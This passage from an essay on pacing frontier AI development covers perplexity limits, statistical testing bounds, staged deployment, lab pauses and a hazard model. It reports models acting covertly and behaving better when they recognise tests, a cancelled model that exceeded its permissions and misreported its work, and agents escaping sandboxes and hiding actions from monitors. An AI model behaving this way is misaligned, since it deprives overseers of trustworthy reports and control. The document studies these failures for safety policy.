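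The proposal lacks most of the details it would need. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that he also did not specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it.

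OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time before their models passed an agreed level, and the first test would be how well people can monitor the models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's private code.

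The AI Futures Project analysed a simple version, in which companies train no model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. Larsen and colleagues found that a company could cheat. A very capable model that never writes the letter Z would satisfy any limit, because it gives Z zero probability and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, which makes its loss infinite. An auditor would notice that, but a developer could cheat more subtly. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.69, and its developer makes it give one token in a hundred about 22,000 times too little probability. That adds 10 to the loss on those tokens and 0.1 to the average, so the model scores 0.79 while predicting the other 99 tokens as well as before. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model to recover what the developer had hidden. Honest changes, such as training on a different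 objective, could also make it unclear what counts as cheating.

The limit also doesn't cover anything after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think today's base models may already be good enough, so companies could respect the limit and still reach the abilities it was supposed to delay. Meanwhile, they would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, and capability could jump if the limit ended or somebody stole those methods. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman adds that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

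Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, and would prefer to combine it with limits on the search for better pretraining methods. They think a loss figure is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra was also glad that OpenAI had published the numbers, and that she called perplexity a natural metric for such limits.

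The milestone is the most important of the missing parts. Without one, the limit either lasts indefinitely or ends when the companies feel they have learned enough. A usable milestone might require a monitor to catch 99 percent of the sabotage attempts that an outside team has planted, with few false alarms, even when the model has been trained to hide them.

### What thirty thousand clean runs can show

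To meet any of these standards, developers eventually need evidence that a failure is rare. A simple calculation shows that they can gather some of this evidence quickly.

If a model fails with probability *f* on each independent run, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, as with repeated attempts in reinforcement learning. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, testers usually ask which *f* would give a clean record only 5 percent of the time:

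(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *f* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, and a rate of 1 in a million takes three million.

If each run lasts an hour, a company can buy enough chips to do all 30,000 at once and finish in an hour. But if the failure appears only after a model has worked on its own for a month, perhaps because mistakes slowly build up in its notes to itself, running 30,000 copies at once still takes a month. At $4 an hour, roughly what Chen and colleagues' agents cost, the test would cost about $86 million, and spending ten times as much would not make it finish sooner. Faster chips would help if the model spent the month computing, but not if it spent the month waiting for people to reply or for experiments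 to finish.

Repairs add more waiting. If the model fails once in 30,000 runs, the bound on its failure rate rises to about 1 in 6,300. If the developer then retrains the model to remove the fault, the count starts again, because the earlier runs tested a different model. Four repairs of two weeks each add eight weeks, however fast the tests are. A model that meets the standard can also fail the test by chance. If its true failure rate is 1 in 30,000, a third of the rate the standard allows, it has only a 37 percent chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure.

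Whether 1 in 10,000 is good enough again depends on the use. At that rate, a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day fails 10,000 times a day. The public might put up with that if the failure were a rude answer, but certainly not if it were working instructions for a biological weapon.

The formula also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, which they seldom are. Thirty thousand runs may cover only 300 kinds of situation, a hundred times each. If the situation determines whether the model fails, the company has only about 300 independent tests, and the bound is 1 in 100. Users also bring situations nobody thought of, and some deliberately look for inputs that make the model fail. Extra compute makes it easy to repeat known situations but helps less in finding new ones.

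### Models that recognise a test

A worse problem arises if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models to reason, before acting, about written rules against covert action, which included withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert action fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini.

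Apollo and OpenAI could not rule out that some of this apparent thirtyfold improvement came from the models getting better at recognizing tests. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that believing they were being tested made the models act covertly less often.

Anthropic found the same difficulty in Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that month. The model said it might be in a test in about 13 percent of its conversations with an automated auditor. It may have recognised tests more often than that, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. In November 2026, Pachocki expected test recognition to keep increasing.

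The 3/*n* calculation can be wrong if the model recognises when it is being tested. If a model recognises 90 percent of its tests and always behaves well in those, only 3,000 of the 30,000 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, even three million clean runs would be no evidence of how it behaves in real use. Testers don't know what percentage the model recognises, so they can't simply correct for it.

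OpenAI's training guidelines recommend that developers measure how often a model recognises a test and set levels at which they will block further progress. They also advise developers to hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward it. Otherwise, training might teach the model to leave out any thought that lowers its score, and people who read its reasoning would lose their best evidence of what it is thinking.

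Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by replaying past requests from real users. This works fairly well for chat. Realistic tests are much harder to build for rare and dangerous situations, such as an apparent chance for the model to copy its parameters to an outside server, because a capable model may well recognize that such a chance is staged.

### Faults that appear only in use

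A developer can learn from real use what tests may miss. OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps, watching what goes wrong, and improving the safeguards before the next step.

A staged release can reveal rare faults that testing would probably miss. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 0.3 percent chance of appearing in 30,000 tests. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, it appears about ten times a day. If the developer starts with 1 percent of users, the fault still appears about once every ten days.

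In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o after its tests had looked fine and users in a trial had liked the new version, although a few expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company didn't test specifically for sycophancy when deciding whether to release a model. Users quickly posted examples of the model flattering them and endorsing bad ideas, and within days OpenAI began to withdraw the update. Public use also helps a company develop defences, because people who try to break a model supply far more attacks to learn from than the company's own testers can invent.

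Iterative deployment worked there because users could see the fault, each instance did limited damage, and OpenAI could restore the old version. A more dangerous failure may have none of these features. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes a severe but recoverable disaster from the permanent loss of what a viable human future needs. Developers can learn from a recoverable disaster, but after a permanent loss they would have no chance to apply the lesson, and an earlier clean record would be little comfort.

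Once a company has published a model's parameters, it can't recall the copies. If the model stays on the company's own computers, the company can stop it, but not instantly. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can halt the output of its research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop command. A thousand agents that each take one action a second could complete up to 35,000 more actions in that time. The delay is longer if we count the time it takes someone to notice the problem and give the command.

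Iterative deployment gives good evidence about failures that are visible, limited and reversible, but that evidence applies only partly to other kinds of failure. A model that has behaved well in chat for a year has had few opportunities to do anything drastic. Giving it tools creates opportunities that its chat record doesn't cover, so the developer has to start again with small permissions and close supervision.

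### Whether the surroundings are ready

An unchanged model can be too dangerous to release in March but acceptable in September if other people have used the six months to prepare. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to monitor, restrain and interrupt them. Nobody can calculate this gap, because neither side has an agreed unit, but a release can become safer as that capacity grows.

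Cybersecurity is the easiest case to work through. A model that finds unknown flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders need time to write a fix, test it, and install it on every machine that runs the software. Microsoft published a fix for one Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, because their owners had not installed it.

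Suppose a new model finds a flaw that affects a million machines, and owners fix half of the machines still affected every 30 days. If defenders get the model 90 days before everyone else, 125,000 machines are still open to attack when the model is released to the public. If owners fix half only every 90 days, as might happen in hospitals and factories that can't easily switch their equipment off, 500,000 are. More compute would help find flaws and write fixes sooner, but it would do little to speed up installation at a hospital that has to schedule a shutdown.

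Other preparations take longer. Laboratories that sell synthetic DNA need to screen orders, banks need ways to recognise cloned voices, and regulators need staff who understand the systems they oversee. Larsen and colleagues argue for slowing down now partly because society isn't ready for AI that improves itself, and partly because alignment and security are inadequate. InfoCom reports that under OpenAI's proposal the limits could rise as people's own abilities develop and as safety techniques improve.

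Holding a model back gives others time to prepare only until someone else releases a comparable one. If Amodei is right that Chinese models are usually six to 12 months behind American ones, an American developer could count on roughly that long at most, and a domestic rival might cut it to weeks. Defenders would also need to know what to prepare for, so the developer would have to tell them early what its unreleased model can do.

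## What developers did when dates and safety tests conflicted

Developers usually set a launch date before they know the results of the safety tests. If the results are late or bad, the company has to delay the launch or compromise on the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have both faced this choice repeatedly since 2024 and have not always chosen the same option.

### Shorter tests in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet that date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the team responsible told the newspaper that a week had been enough time to finish the tests, but that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners, but that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

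In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release, but some testers of o3, a reasoning model, had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months of testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations faster and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

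More machines can make up for a shorter testing period when the tests can run in parallel. Suppose a team could make 30,000 automated runs in 26 weeks. In one week, the same machines would make about 1,150. If none failed, the team could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 385, instead of 1 in 10,000. With 26 times as many machines, it could make all 30,000 runs in a week. But a one-week test will probably miss a weakness that experts find only after two months with a model, however many machines the company has. In all these cases, the company can truthfully announce that the model passed, and readers can't tell from the announcement how much testing the company did.

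OpenAI also delayed a release for safety reasons in July 2025. Days before the planned launch of its first open-weight model in years, Altman postponed it to run more safety tests and said he did not know how long they would take, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo*. The model came out in early August. Extra testing matters more for an open-weight model than for ChatGPT, because anyone can download the model's parameters and OpenAI can't withdraw them afterwards.

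### The release OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that the company had cancelled the release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, especially in handling tasks without human help.

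The new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was less likely to stop before finishing a task, a habit OpenAI calls "model laziness". But it was more likely to continue without asking the user for permission, and it sometimes used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It also gave less reliable accounts of what it had and hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either staying within its authorisation or reporting its work to the user.

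Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and getting it to persist when it meets an obstacle. An example with invented numbers shows how greater persistence can lead to more violations, even if the model is no more willing to break a rule than before. Suppose a model finishes 80 of every 100 tasks without trouble and meets an obstacle in the other 20, and it can get past only half of these obstacles without exceeding its permissions. The old model gives up on 16 of the 20 and finishes four, two properly and two by overstepping. The new model gives up on only four and finishes 16, eight properly and eight by overstepping. Its completion rate rises from 84 to 96 percent, and its violations rise from two to eight.

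To gain the persistence without the extra violations, OpenAI would have to teach the model to stop at six of those eight obstacles. The model would need to recognise that it should work around a failed download but not a refused permission. Poor reporting makes the problem worse. If the old model reports half of its violations and the new one a quarter, the number of unreported violations rises from one to six.

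In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, said the information released did not show how likely OpenAI's model was to cause harm. He still thought OpenAI was right to withhold it, and compared releasing it to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

Capability can improve from one model to the next while alignment gets worse. OpenAI had the more persistent model it had planned for October, but the model was less aligned than GPT-6 Astra. A forecast of the next release based only on the capability trend would have been wrong. One model isn't enough to tell how often this happens, and OpenAI may yet find a specific training mistake that it can avoid next time.

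OpenAI apparently expects to fix the deceptive behaviour without starting again. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warned in the Science Media Centre collection that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault may not remove the cause of the fault. He wants evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests, and independent oversight of the decision.

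Cancelling a release protects only the people who would have used the product. As ITPro noted, most incidents involving OpenAI's agents happened during the company's own evaluations, and OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. Jain said OpenAI also wants development inside the company to be safe, but that it has "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users.

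### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI also interrupted training twice in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, gives two reasons for the first interruption. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July, and early evidence suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

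OpenAI first stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather more evidence about the models' behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the large run restarted on 28 August, though some smaller experiments stayed on hold.

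OpenAI set new conditions for this work. Researchers had to isolate models more strictly from the internet and other internal systems, and automated monitors had to watch all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which the more capable models used tools. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert has the highest priority and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the activity is detected.

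Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it covers. A fixed number of chips can therefore do about 17 percent less of that work, the equivalent of losing two months a year. Where monitoring applies, it wouldn't be called a delay, but it reduces a year's research by more than the two-week pause did.

Altman explained the pause by saying that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. The two companies disagreed about whether better safeguards must be in place before training continues or can be added along the way.

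OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause. It had decided to limit access to the model's advanced cyber features (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). This let OpenAI launch soon without treating the model as safe for every use.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1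 October.

Eleven days is very little time to find and repair such flaws. Security testing may be one kind of safety work that extra compute speeds up, because many agents can look for weaknesses at once and an escape is easy to recognise. But flaws may remain even after testing stops finding new ones. OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

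The public learned of the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses that they found during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the repairs.

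OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna during the pause, going by the dates Gangwar gives. But security work took people away from other projects. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

In their 30 November essay, Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI often makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards (The Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Turns 4*, 2026). They want shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control over the future, and they asked every frontier developer to promise the same.

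Altman expects monitoring and alignment to determine how fast AI progresses in the near term, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). After that, the essay argues, people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they no longer understood it. If so, passing every alignment test would not be enough to make such a system ready.

### Anthropic drops a pledge and delays its models

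Anthropic once promised to pause training of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. It made this promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, where it also promised to define ASL-4, the fourth of its safety levels, by the time a model reached the third.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without fully keeping that second promise, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for the fourth level. But the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was nearing a threshold, and the newer policy did not describe these in detail.

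In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The argument is coherent, but it means Anthropic's decision to pause depends on its rivals as well as its own safeguards.

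That same month Anthropic began holding back Mythos, its most capable model in cybersecurity. It gave access to approved organisations first and released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, research and labs, said then that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting from February to June, as quoted by Tech Trenches.

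Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, saying it wanted to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller research projects continue during the delay, and Amodei has promised to extend it if progress is too slow, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

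Mathur reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mostly people who had worked on reinforcement learning, pretraining or running models, and is now moving more than 100 others. Before it adopts significant new training methods, the company also assesses whether they would make models less safe or harder to monitor. These measures take more effort than changing a date would, and they fit Amodei's view that the value of a delay depends on how people use the time.

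Two other delays have no end date. Anthropic is holding back the general release of some newer frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm. It has also postponed the full internal deployment of one advanced model for more testing and better monitoring, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. Scripps News reported that Amodei called the delays costly.

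### Fourteen days or ninety

Anthropic's waiting period applies to every model that advances the frontier, whether or not anyone has found a fault. For 14 days after training such a model, the company will not use it for research meant to make later models more capable, but researchers may still use it for alignment, security and other safety work.

Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would be at least four times as long, and an agency could extend it substantially. Anthropic calls its own version an experiment and a small first step.

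Olle Häggström, a Swedish professor of mathematical statistics, considers a 14-day wait far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that people will lose control of AI after six more generations of Claude. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then delay that loss of control by 84 days. He considers even this optimistic, because it assumes that six generations remain and that no other progress happens during the waits. Under the same assumptions, the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the law would delay it by 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months.

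Häggström mainly objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait on its own. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its rivals do. Some people call this position SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

The forum user RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He supposes that things have about an 80 percent chance of going right if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI quickly, but only 60 percent if someone else in the race does. Under those odds, Anthropic would make disaster more likely by stopping alone.

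This reasoning assumes that one company's decision to stop wouldn't change what everyone else does. Stopping might also bring about a general slowdown. If a slowdown raised the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent, stopping would need more than a 57 percent chance of causing one to be worthwhile. That threshold would be lower if the gap between Anthropic and its rivals were smaller. For example, it would be 14 percent if the chance of a good outcome were 65 percent with Anthropic and 60 percent with its rivals. The dispute therefore depends partly on how much safer Anthropic is than its competitors, which no outside test has measured.

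### What outsiders can verify

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't audit Anthropic's standard for starting the training run any more than they can audit its dates, because the company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The blog makes a similar objection to the 14-day wait, since Anthropic decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety research, and Amodei's essay does not say that anyone will check which projects used the new model.

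The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October gives some support to the company's account. According to the passage quoted by Tech Trenches, the company had delayed pretraining its next base model by more than a month to protect the model's parameters from theft. Anthropic therefore disclosed the delay before the original start date and more than a month before Amodei's essay. Tech Trenches believes Anthropic did change its schedule, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the quoted passage includes neither the original date nor the standard to be met before training could start, and it gives only security as the reason for the delay, while Amodei also mentions alignment.

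A real delay could also have an ordinary explanation. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later training anyway. Others reply that a fake pause would lose trust for very little gain and that an employee would probably expose it. These are good reasons to doubt a deliberate deception, but weaker reasons to doubt that the company timed a real delay for when it would lose little by it.

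Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, could check much of this. They could record the planned start, the standard and the reason for any change. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but Mowshowitz says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access it promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

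Critics also point out that companies kept releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Google continued to release models too. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that The Washington Post made the same point about the leading companies in general.

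This criticism applies more to broad promises to slow down than to the delay in pretraining. The models released in the autumn had finished pretraining before November, so the delay could not have affected them. If the delay slows Anthropic's releases at all, it will do so in 2027. A company can also release one model that meets its standard while holding back another that doesn't. Judging whether Anthropic did this requires the test results for both models.

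### A moved date and a weakened test

When a planned launch conflicts with a safety test, the company can change several things:

| What the company changes | Example | Effect on the standard |
|---|---|---|
| The date | OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | It stays the same, and the company takes longer to meet it |
| The product | GPT-6 Astra with limited access to cyber features | It stays the same for a narrower use |
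| The amount of testing | GPT-4o, May 2024 | The pass mark stays the same, but less evidence supports a pass |
| The rule | Anthropic's pause pledge, February 2026 | The company no longer has to do what it promised |

Delaying a release mostly hurts the company itself, through lost sales or a smaller lead. If the company shortens the safety test instead, it keeps the sales, but users or the public bear more of the risk. A company under commercial pressure therefore has a reason to shorten tests, even when everyone involved believes the model is probably safe.

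A developer may change a safety rule without weakening it, for example after discovering that an old test measures the wrong thing. But if the company changes a test after a model has failed it, or when a launch is near, outsiders can't easily tell whether the change is a correction or an excuse. The company could publish the results under both versions, so that everyone could see whether the model passed the old one.

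A company can also delay a date without setting a demanding safety standard. If Anthropic begins pretraining in January and says it is satisfied, it may have met a demanding target, or it may simply have waited six weeks and started as planned. The promise to extend the delay is much more informative if the company wrote down beforehand what would make it wait until February. Safety cases and loss limits such as Pachocki's could serve this purpose, but only if someone outside the company can compare the result with the target.

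OpenAI and Anthropic announced most of their delays themselves, often explaining how seriously they take safety, but the public learned about the compressed tests of 2024 and 2025 from people who knew about them and spoke to newspapers. Companies have much more reason to publicise a postponed launch than a shortened test, so a count of announced delays is a poor guide to how often they put safety ahead of a launch date.

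## A worked model of how long to wait

A delay is worthwhile only if safety research achieves enough in the meantime, and nobody has measured how much it achieves in a month. If it achieves nothing, waiting a month mostly adds a month in which today's models could go wrong. A formal model can show how much the best length of delay depends on the rate of safety progress, though it can't supply the rate itself.

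### Hazard and probability

Models of this kind usually measure danger as a hazard, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time. If they add up to *H*, then:

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−*H*)

A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives an 11 percent chance of a catastrophe within the year. A hazard can be greater than 1 because it is a rate. At 2.82 a month, the chance of a catastrophe within one month is 94 percent.

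A small hazard that lasts for years can add up to more risk than a large one that passes quickly. A hazard rate of 0.01 a month over five years gives a 45 percent risk, while a rate of 0.5 for a single month gives 39 percent. Slowing down can therefore increase the total risk even if it makes every month safer.

### A company that divides its compute three ways

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models an AI company between two milestones. At the first, AI fully automates software engineering. At the second, it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from the first to the second. Its compute doubles every six months, and it allocates half to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers.

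Capability research speeds up as the models improve, because they help with it. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. The danger itself has two sources. One is operating a model, which adds risk for as long as the model exists. The other is advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, which adds risk with each gain in capability, whatever the speed. Gan combines them like this:

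hazard = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the monthly danger of operating the current model, *k* is the danger added by each unit of capability gained, and *v* is the number of units gained per month. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the hazard. During a pause, *v* is zero, but *h* remains.

A regulator makes two promises about this company. The first is that the combined hazard for the three leading companies will not exceed 0.0492 a month, which is about a 4.8 percent chance each month. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. Gan includes the second promise because a rival could overtake a company that waits longer. The regulator has to choose the rules before anyone knows how productive safety research is.

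### Whether the regulator can keep both promises

Without any safety work, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap. To meet the cap, the company has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times, since 2^5.8 is roughly 57.

With its usual 5 percent of compute, safety research removes 8.3 percent of the hazard each month, so the hazard halves in about eight months. Putting all compute into safety gives researchers 20 times as much. Gan assumes that half of their learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of compute. They therefore learn only 2.74 times as fast (0.5 + 0.5 × √20), and the hazard halves in 2.9 months.

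At that speed, the necessary halvings take about 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, which is the 18 it needs at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can keep both promises.

Even 0.57 is optimistic, because the calculation assumes every chip goes to safety and leaves none to build the final model. Gan also tests a plan that a company could carry out. The company stops advancing for the first 12 months and puts all its compute into safety. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can repeat its original development path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and keep the rest on safety. With this plan, the company can keep both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Gan can't say whether some other plan would work if productivity is between 0.57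 and 0.69 times the assumed level.

At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed with the assumed productivity. Customers get nothing for 30 months, but over five years they lose only 13 percent of the value of the services, because compute keeps growing and most of the value comes late in the period.

If the regulator could be sure that research is as productive as assumed, customers could lose less. The company would study safety for 7.5 months, then give 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, though still about half of the value in the first two years, and the risk would again be 8 percent. Better evidence about productivity would therefore greatly reduce customers' losses, even if productivity stayed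 the same.

The cap alone limits risk much less than these results suggest. A company whose hazard stayed at 0.0492 for 30 months would obey the rule every month and still run a 77 percent risk. Gan's plans carry less risk because the hazard stays well below the cap for most of the period.

### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs are unmeasured judgements by the AI Futures Project: the 18 months, the 75 percent risk at full speed, the year of permitted delay and the number of leading companies. The project also judged that a system of safety cases and risk limits could reduce the risk to about 40 percent. To convert this into a productivity figure, Gan treated the system as a one-year pause at the start, with the company's compute frozen, and calculated how productive safety research would have to be that year to achieve the same reduction. The 8.3 percent a month and every result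 that uses it depend on this step.

Other forecasters expect much less danger. Gan cites an estimate of a 25 percent chance of AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Those figures leave the thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 unchanged, but only because Gan lowers the cap in proportion to the danger. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent and the cap stayed at 0.0492, the final model would exceed the cap by a factor of about 12 rather than 57. The company would then need about 10.5 months of safety work, and the lower threshold would fall to about 0.35.

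Gan also assumes that the company obeys, that assessors can measure the hazard, and that the danger ends once the company reaches the final milestone. The assumption about compute seems the least realistic. In the 12-month plan, the company's compute grows 32-fold even though it has no customers for two and a half years, so somebody else would have to pay for the growth.

### What happens if safety research achieves little

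A company under a fixed cap has to wait longer when research is less productive. In Gan's simulations, the delay is 25 months at half the assumed productivity and 52 months at a quarter. At a quarter, if the risk at full speed is still 75 percent, the cap raises total risk by 20 percentage points, because the modest hazard during the long wait adds up to more than the risk the company avoids.

Regulators could instead fix how the company divides its compute. One such rule gives 7.7 percent to capability research and 25 percent to safety research. Everyone then knows when each milestone will arrive, but the risk depends on how good the safety research is. If that research achieves nothing, the rule raises the risk by 5.4 points, because the company spends more time with each dangerous model.

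An idle delay is worthless, with one exception. A 12-month pause at the very start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if research is useless, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the company later gets through the most dangerous levels faster. This works only if speed adds no danger of its own. A sudden burst of progress after a pause could easily be more dangerous than steady progress, and the benefit might then disappear.

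### Pausing early or late

A company that can pause only once has a reason to wait for better models, since researchers may learn more from them. It also has a reason to pause now, because whatever they learn later can't protect anyone from the models that came before. For a short pause, after which the company continues as it would have done, Gan puts the trade-off in one formula:

value of a month's pause = *m* × *A* − *w*

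Here *m* is the safety knowledge gained in the month, *A* is the hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard of staying with the current model for the month. At the start *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.002, so waiting a month removes about 0.117 from the total hazard. By month 16 the value is negative, because by then the current model is dangerous to keep running and little hazard remains ahead for new knowledge to reduce.

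This assumes that a month of research is worth the same at any stage and that its results never go out of date. Gan relaxes both assumptions for a 12-month pause in which the capability team's compute goes to safety:

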